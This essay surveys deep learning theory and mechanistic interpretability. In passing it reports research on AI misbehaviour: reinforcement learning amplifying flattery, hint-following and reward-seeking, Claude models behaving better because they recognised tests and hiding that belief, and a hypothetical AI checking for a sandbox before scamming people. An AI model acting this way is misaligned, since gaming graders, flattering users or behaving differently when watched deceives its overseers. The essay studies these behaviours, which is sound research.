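Theorists worked out the full set of rules while trying to find an infinitely wide network that still learns features. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues applied the rules by searching for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then using those settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as large. It beat the published scores of the original GPT-3 model of that size. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining.

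Theory has also corrected a rule of thumb about batch size. Practitioners found that if they doubled both the batch size and the learning rate, they could take half as many steps and training would follow nearly the same path. Theorists explained this by treating the randomness of small batches like the jostling of a particle in a fluid. The same approach gives a different rule for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. With these, the learning rate should only double when the batch size quadruples.

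These results save money, which answers the complaint that theory has no practical use. Developers can also get these savings by experiment. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed its first large language model, it trained many smaller ones and fitted curves to their best learning rates and batch sizes. Such curves may be just as useful as the theory until the developer changes something they don't cover. The theory is a better guide to which changes will matter, although it too covers only part of a modern model's design.

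### Singular learning theory

Learning rates affect how well training works, but alignment depends more on which solution training finds. Singular learning theory addresses this question. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. If a network multiplies two weights together, for example, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 have the same effect. The lowest points of the loss then form a valley, or several valleys that cross, rather than the bottom of a bowl.

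The theory measures how much room there is near a good solution. Suppose the loss depends on two weights and is shaped like a bowl, and consider the nearby settings whose loss is within a certain margin of the lowest value. If the margin shrinks to a hundredth of its size, only a hundredth of those settings remain. In a valley, where only one of the weights matters, a tenth remain. Watanabe's learning coefficient, written here as c, captures this difference and is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley. A lower coefficient means that more settings produce nearly the same result, and the theory treats such a solution as simpler.

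In the theory's idealised kind of learning, which weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data, the favoured region is the one with the lowest value of

nL + c log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss in that region. Suppose a shortcut has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while the rule that developers intended has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut scores about 179 and the intended rule about 445, so learning favours the shortcut. With 100,000 examples the scores are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the intended rule wins. The change comes at about 43,000 examples. This is the calculation behind Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' warning that a limited amount of data can favour a simple but wrong solution.

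Supporters want to use the coefficient to show that the data shape the valleys, that the valleys correspond to structures inside the network, and that those structures determine how it generalises. Experiments support some of this. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages that matched new abilities, such as predicting from common word pairs and later copying a phrase that had appeared earlier in the text. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It predicts that training will move from simple policies that earn poor rewards to complex policies that earn good ones. In a small grid world, the shortfall in reward dropped in sudden steps while the coefficient rose.

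Tests of the theory on larger models have been less demanding. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient in language models with up to more than a billion parameters and found that it closely followed how hard the models were to compress. This suggests that the estimates measure some kind of complexity at that scale, but does not show that they can be used to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

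Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the theory does not explain why networks generalise well. It implies that learning tends towards solutions with plenty of room around them, but not that those solutions fit the real world. Somebody could design a model in which useless rules had the most room, and Watanabe's formula would apply equally well. The theory would have to explain why the structures that are simple for networks are so often useful. The formula also describes idealised learning, whereas developers use gradient descent, which may never reach the favoured region. Skalse's objection counts against the theory as a full explanation of generalisation, but it matters less to researchers who use the coefficient to detect when a network has changed internally.

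### What reinforcement learning amplifies

In the work closest to alignment, researchers study why reinforcement learning makes some habits more common. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used to concentrate on evaluating existing models. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it announced that these evaluations had become its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." It now mainly studies how scheming might develop as training changes.

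In December, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced the Trait Selection Decomposition framework. A trait is any property that a model's answers may or may not have, such as flattery or reasoning about the grader. The framework measures how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. The team hopes researchers can use such measurements to test arguments about misalignment that have so far been mostly verbal.

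A related paper shows how this kind of accounting works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population of animals and a training step as a generation. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, the change in its average level is

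ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers with the trait tend to be the ones that gain probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all the others by 0.95. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises by 4 percentage points, to 24 per cent. The rise is the same whether the grader rewarded flattery or something that often came with it. If no answer had flattered the user before the step, the step could not have increased flattery.

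Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When at least half the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The covariance closely tracked the change throughout.

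That agreement is to be expected, because the equation is true by definition. The researchers needed the model from after each step to calculate ω, so they could account for a change but not predict it. Traits inside the network, including anything like a goal, are also difficult to track. Training may change how the network represents a trait, and the same measurement would then no longer capture the same thing. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured.

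### Would more varied training produce reward-seekers?

Forecasting requires specifying in advance which answers will become more probable. For example, the blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because a way of thinking that works on many kinds of task can beat skills that each work on only one.

The post works this out in a toy model. On each attempt at a task, the AI either thinks about the reward, with probability p, or relies on skills specific to that task. If these approaches earn average rewards of r and l, the expected reward is

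R = pr + (1 − p)l

The post describes p and l with S-shaped curves, which keep both between 0 and 1. Training then pushes reward-seeking up in proportion to p(1 − p)(r − l), and local skill in proportion to (1 − p)l(1 − l).

Suppose an AI starts out seeking reward in one of every 1,000 attempts, and that reward-seeking earns 0.6 while local skill earns 0.4. The push on reward-seeking is about 0.0002 and the push on local skill is 0.24, which is 1,200 times as strong. The AI will probably get good at the task before thinking about the reward becomes useful. Now suppose the AI trains on 1,000 such tasks, with reward-seeking carrying over fully between them and local skills not carrying over at all. The pushes on reward-seeking add up to about 0.2, nearly as strong as the push on local skill in each task.

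In the post's simulations, which covered up to 10,000 tasks, reward-seeking needed more tasks to win the rarer it was at the start, and the relation was roughly a power law. The factor p(1 − p) gives a trait that begins at 10 per cent about 90 times the push of one that begins at 0.1 per cent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses them to argue that developers should pay attention to a model's alignment before reinforcement learning begins.

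The post stresses that its toy model's assumptions are unrealistic. The model assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that local skills never help with reward-seeking. A reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should strengthen honest general skills too, so the prediction depends on whether thinking about the grader earns more reward than those skills do.

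Van der Weij and colleagues report that their framework held up in several reinforcement learning pipelines. To test the blog post's forecast about variety, researchers would need to train copies of one model on few or many kinds of task, with equal total computation, and compare how strongly each copy sides with its grader. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues can't settle this because it compared early and late points in one training run and did not vary the tasks independently.

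The evidence from other models is mixed as well. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That might mean Olmo's training was too short or too narrow, or that the o3 result doesn't generalise. Because no one has stated how much variety is enough, the hypothesis is compatible with either result and does not yet predict anything about Olmo.

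### Objections to a theory of deep learning

Mathematicians have studied neural networks since the middle of the twentieth century, but developers still rely mostly on trial and error. Simon and colleagues argue that earlier theorists were asking different questions, about what a network could represent in principle or how badly a learning method could do in the worst case. Deep networks worked much better than those theories could guarantee, so theorists began to measure real networks and look for laws. This is a fair reason not to count all those decades against current theoretical work. Better evidence for that work is that recent theorists have made predictions that experimenters could check, such as learning rates for larger models.

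Critics also complain that theorists study simplified networks, such as ones without nonlinear steps or with infinitely many neurons, rather than the networks companies sell. Simon and colleagues compare these models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists studied to develop ideas they later applied to much larger atoms. But they admit that each model captures only part of what real networks do and that no theory yet unites them. Physicists also knew that the same forces act in every atom, whereas a simplified network may leave out something essential, so each result has to be tested on a real network. In such tests, real networks also learned simple patterns first, but they did not need the huge amounts of data that lazy networks need.

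Theorists may also be describing networks at the wrong level. Somebody who knew the exact curvature of the loss would still not know whether a model lies. Simon and colleagues answer that no theory should describe everything, just as a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They leave the details of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability. Betley (2026), whose team discovered emergent misalignment, thinks researchers may lack the right words altogether. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* suggests describing models by "cognitive patterns", the computations that influence what a model does and that training strengthens or weakens. If that is right, theorists of training and people who study behaviour could at least talk about the same objects.

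Finally, even if AI systems soon become better at this research than people, human theorists may not be wasting their time, because people would still have to decide whether to rely on the results. AI might well speed up the work, since experimenters can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment easily. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody also has to establish that the assumptions describe the actual model. Simon and colleagues want a theory that is simple and illuminating. A theory that only an AI could follow would not meet that standard, and it would be an awkward basis for trusting AI.

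### Predicting a loss and predicting a goal

The successes so far concern quantities that training acts on directly, such as the loss, its curvature and the weights. The weights may change in a surprisingly regular way during reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) found that the main part of this change grows linearly across 13 language models. Extrapolating the weights from early training made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 per cent of reasoning performance. The paper did not, however, predict what the finished model would try to do.

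Nobody can yet make the second kind of prediction reliably. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments.

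One difficulty is that a theory of typical behaviour can be very accurate and still miss the cases that matter most for alignment. Suppose a model behaves normally except on one prompt in a million, where its loss is higher by 5. Its average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too small to detect with any scaling law when the loss is about 1.9. If the odd behaviour occurs only on prompts missing from the data, the measured loss does not change.

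The trait frameworks come closer, because researchers can choose a trait that matters for alignment and follow it directly, but they have to think of the trait first. Before 2025, hardly anybody would have thought to track admiration for dictators while training a model to write insecure code. Researchers also need a way to measure a goal, which a model's answers alone may not reveal. Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will contribute to safety partly by supporting researchers who look inside the network.

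## Can looking inside networks supply the missing explanations?

Learning mechanics is about what training tends to produce, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability study one finished network at a time. They can change any number inside it and run the same input again, which no biologist can do with a cell. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares these researchers to physicists who could measure and move every atom. That access would not by itself explain why it rains, just as access to every number in a network does not by itself explain the network's behavior.

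### Activations and features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers marks a point in a space with d dimensions. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The further the point lies in the "French" direction, for example, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. A concept represented in this way is called a feature.

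Many neurons respond to several unrelated features rather than just one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of code and people's names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

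A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation changes when any of the three features is present, so the neuron seems to have three unrelated functions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so all three features are read correctly. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B are each read at half their true strength. Such errors hardly matter if features are rare. If each feature is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, two will occur together in only about 0.03 per cent.

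*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic paper that first appeared in 2024, notes that small artificial networks definitely use superposition in some situations. It is less certain that superposition explains why individual neurons in large models respond to unrelated things, and a November 2026 review of the whole field by Barez and colleagues still lists this explanation as a hypothesis.

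### Dictionaries of features

If features overlap, someone has to separate them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the usual assumption, which is that the activations h are roughly a sum of feature directions:

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each w is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength. There may be far more features than neurons, but only a few have a strength above zero at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such a dictionary. It turns the activations into a long list of strengths and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Its training reduces

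|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where ĥ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. People, or another language model, then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active on the text they checked.

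Like the Human Genome Project, this is data-first science, since the researchers compiled a list of parts without guessing beforehand what would be on it. But this list depends more on the method than a DNA sequence does. Two laboratories that sequence the same DNA get the same letters. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data in 2025, changing only the random starting point, the dictionaries shared about 30 per cent of their features. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and with some of the usual overall scores they could not reliably tell the results from those for trained networks. A feature that is easy to name may therefore have little to do with anything the network learned.

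### A circuit from input to output

Researchers also have to show what the parts do. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published one for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases.

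The circuit has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads look back, find the first "John" and record that this name is a repeat.
2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this record and send a signal to avoid John.
3. Heads called name movers look from "to" back at the names. Because of the signal they look mostly at Mary, and they copy that name into the prediction.

To check that these heads were enough, the team kept 26 of them and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. This removed any information about which name was repeated. They left the layers of neurons unchanged. They measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio of Mary's probability to John's, which averaged 3.56 for the whole model and about 3.10 for the circuit. By this measure, the circuit accounts for 87 per cent of the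 preference. These averages correspond to Mary being about 35 times as likely as John in the full model and about 22 times as likely in the circuit.

The explanation also predicted a failure. The circuit works by avoiding the repeated name, so the model should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. The team tried sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a bottle of milk to". The share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name the higher probability rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Tests on the original kind of sentence would not have revealed this weakness.

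Interventions can mislead too. When the team switched off the name movers, the preference fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. Anyone who ran that experiment first might have concluded that the name movers did nothing. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that small changes in how researchers switch parts off can greatly change scores like the 87 per cent. The study also took a lot of work, though it covered only one kind of sentence in a very small model.

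### When does a list of parts explain something?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network should match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Suppose two machines add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, while the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both get 5,050. If a fault adds 1 to the number each machine holds just before its last step, the first gives 5,051 and the second gives 5,050.5. Somebody who was mistaken about which method a machine used would predict its output correctly in normal operation but not after this fault.

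They also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's test for whether activations represent something. The activations must contain the information, the rest of the network must use it, and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong. Many entries in a feature dictionary have passed only the first part of this test. The genetic studies of haemoglobin had a similar gap, which researchers filled with experiments on the genes.

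In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced routes between features in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They said their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they traced the routes in an approximate copy of the model built from dictionary features, so they had to check each result on the original.

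### Disappointing dictionaries

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had performed poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, which fits a single direction to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't been fitted to. A detector based on one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector combining about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on new kinds of request.

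This was a serious setback because explanations should be most useful when conditions change, and here the dictionary performed worse under a distribution shift than a method that provides no explanation. Dictionaries also lose some of the information in a model's activations. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

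The comparison was a little unfair to dictionaries, because a probe needs labelled examples, which means somebody must already know what to look for. OpenAI found its persona features for emergent misalignment by ranking a dictionary's entries, without having to guess that a "toxic persona" existed.

### Full explanation or useful interventions?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the DeepMind team said it had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that could directly help people handle advanced AI, and measures progress by experiment. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team used to seek a full understanding of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that may help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed partly because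 newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and partly because Anthropic needs to find out why its models misbehaved in real incidents.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a good example of the newer style. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model describes activations in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read and helped AI auditors investigate models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the team confirmed its main findings by other methods. The method also doesn't identify which parts of the model produced the activations, so the descriptions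 are closer to clues than to mechanistic explanations.

Other researchers still want the full explanation, and some try to make it easier to find by changing the network. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits these models used for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, but training and running such models took at least 100 times as much computation.

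The case for a pragmatic approach is strong if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, because a partial tool that works now is better than a complete theory that comes too late. But researchers have to set up tasks to measure their progress, so they will mostly get better at finding failures they have already thought of. Barez and colleagues count six approaches to interpretability, including these two, and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it isn't clear whether current methods are suited to the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

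### Are neurons the right parts after all?

Researchers also still disagree about what a network's parts are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to give up on single neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the original case for superposition. The most famous example given for it was a neuron in an early image classifier, Inception v1, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

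Cammarata explains most of the other odd mixtures by the way neurons grow. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The things it detects look unrelated unless you have seen the steps between them. He also retrained Inception v1 with modern improvements to its design, keeping the size and the data the same. In the last layer, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 or 100 per cent.

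Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Some of the improvement comes from better tools and newer models, but some depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He warns against relying too heavily on the 90 per cent figure and calls his essay a working hypothesis.

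*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to a model's answer as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

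Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a model whose neurons are divided into many groups, called "experts", only a few of which are used for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

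In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both sides could be right, since each neuron might have a clear function while 286,000 of them together remain impossible to follow.

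Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. The neuron descriptions also need to hold outside the text that researchers used to test them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including in models not yet built. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail on the unusual prompts that matter for anticipating such behaviour.

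Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, some directions must still overlap. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds a fixed vector to a running total that all the layers share. The total has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of the model's 458,752 neuron vectors can all be at right angles to one another. The main disagreement is therefore about whether researchers must build a dictionary before studying a network or can start with its existing neurons.

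### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

All these researchers assume there is something in a network that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms a network uses to generalise. They regard it as necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

The argument is that training data inherit regularities from the world, and a network that handles cases it hasn't seen must have captured some of them. A regularity can be stated more briefly than the cases it covers, just as an equation for a pendulum is shorter than a record of its positions. So a network that generalises should contain structure that can be described briefly, whereas one that has memorised random answers need not.

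The best evidence comes from small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add two numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, including pairs it had not seen in training. It had turned the numbers a and b into angles and combined them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

where w sets how quickly the angle turns. Nobody had built this method in. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that networks with a slightly different design could do the same task in another way, which people could also understand. An explanation of one network may thus be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

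The argument is weakest where it assumes that a brief explanation is an understandable one. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation can also be much shorter than the model and still be too long to read. Shortening the description of a trillion-parameter model to a thousandth of its length would leave a billion numbers. Many things that people want from AI, such as tact, may not have a simple theory like the one for addition. If so, Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex would apply to much of what a large model has learned. The principle could still hold for the parts that matter most for alignment, but nobody has shown which parts those are.

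### A known mechanism in an unknown environment

A blog post called *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that even if researchers understood a model's mechanism, they still couldn't predict what it would do in a new environment. Ecologists have this problem with invasive species, whose effects may be explainable afterwards but depend on too many interactions to be calculated in advance, as an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years. The post calls such systems computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut gives the result sooner than letting the system run. An AI agent that acts among people and other programs is probably such a system, in which case the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in exactly that environment.

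A reader named Erik agreed that nobody could predict an advanced AI's actions in detail, but replied that safety may not require it. People can predict that the chess program AlphaZero will win without predicting each of its moves. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that an AI uses to check whether it is still in a training sandbox. If changing the result of that check made the AI try to scam people, they would have an important warning without simulating the outside world. The post's author accepted that such coarse predictions might be possible, but remained somewhat pessimistic and preferred to make experiments on AI less dangerous, much as virologists work in sealed laboratories.

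Erik's reply is convincing about warnings, since Kevin Wang and colleagues predicted which sentences would confuse GPT-2 without knowing who would write them or why. Finding a sandbox check would also tell researchers something definite. Reassurance is harder, because a check they failed to find might be in a part of the network they don't understand, and at present that is nearly all of it. An agent can also alter its own later inputs, for example by writing notes to itself, so even a full account of how it responds to each input would not show which inputs it will receive.

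### Decisions about real models

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal activity associated with the model recognizing tests, and suppressed that activity. The model then behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behavior came from knowing it was being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, said this work influenced his change of direction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Anthropic learned more about both models from these findings, but the effect on its decisions is less visible, since it released both.

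Linear probes have gone further into everyday use. In 2026 János Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had deployed them in Gemini to detect misuse. This gives Google some control over a particular risk without requiring an explanation of the model's behavior.

Interpretability has also helped researchers correct training data. According to Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, the startup Goodfire used Ai2's training data and code in 2026 to predict how preference training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested corrections that kept the model's other improvements. OpenAI has shown interest in Goodfire too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times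 while OpenAI staff were trying to find out why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

Looking inside a network can also show whether a safety measure works as well as its test score suggests. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and check the result by asking the model questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. If a company relied on the test score and published such a model's weights, someone else might recover the knowledge the company thought it had deleted.
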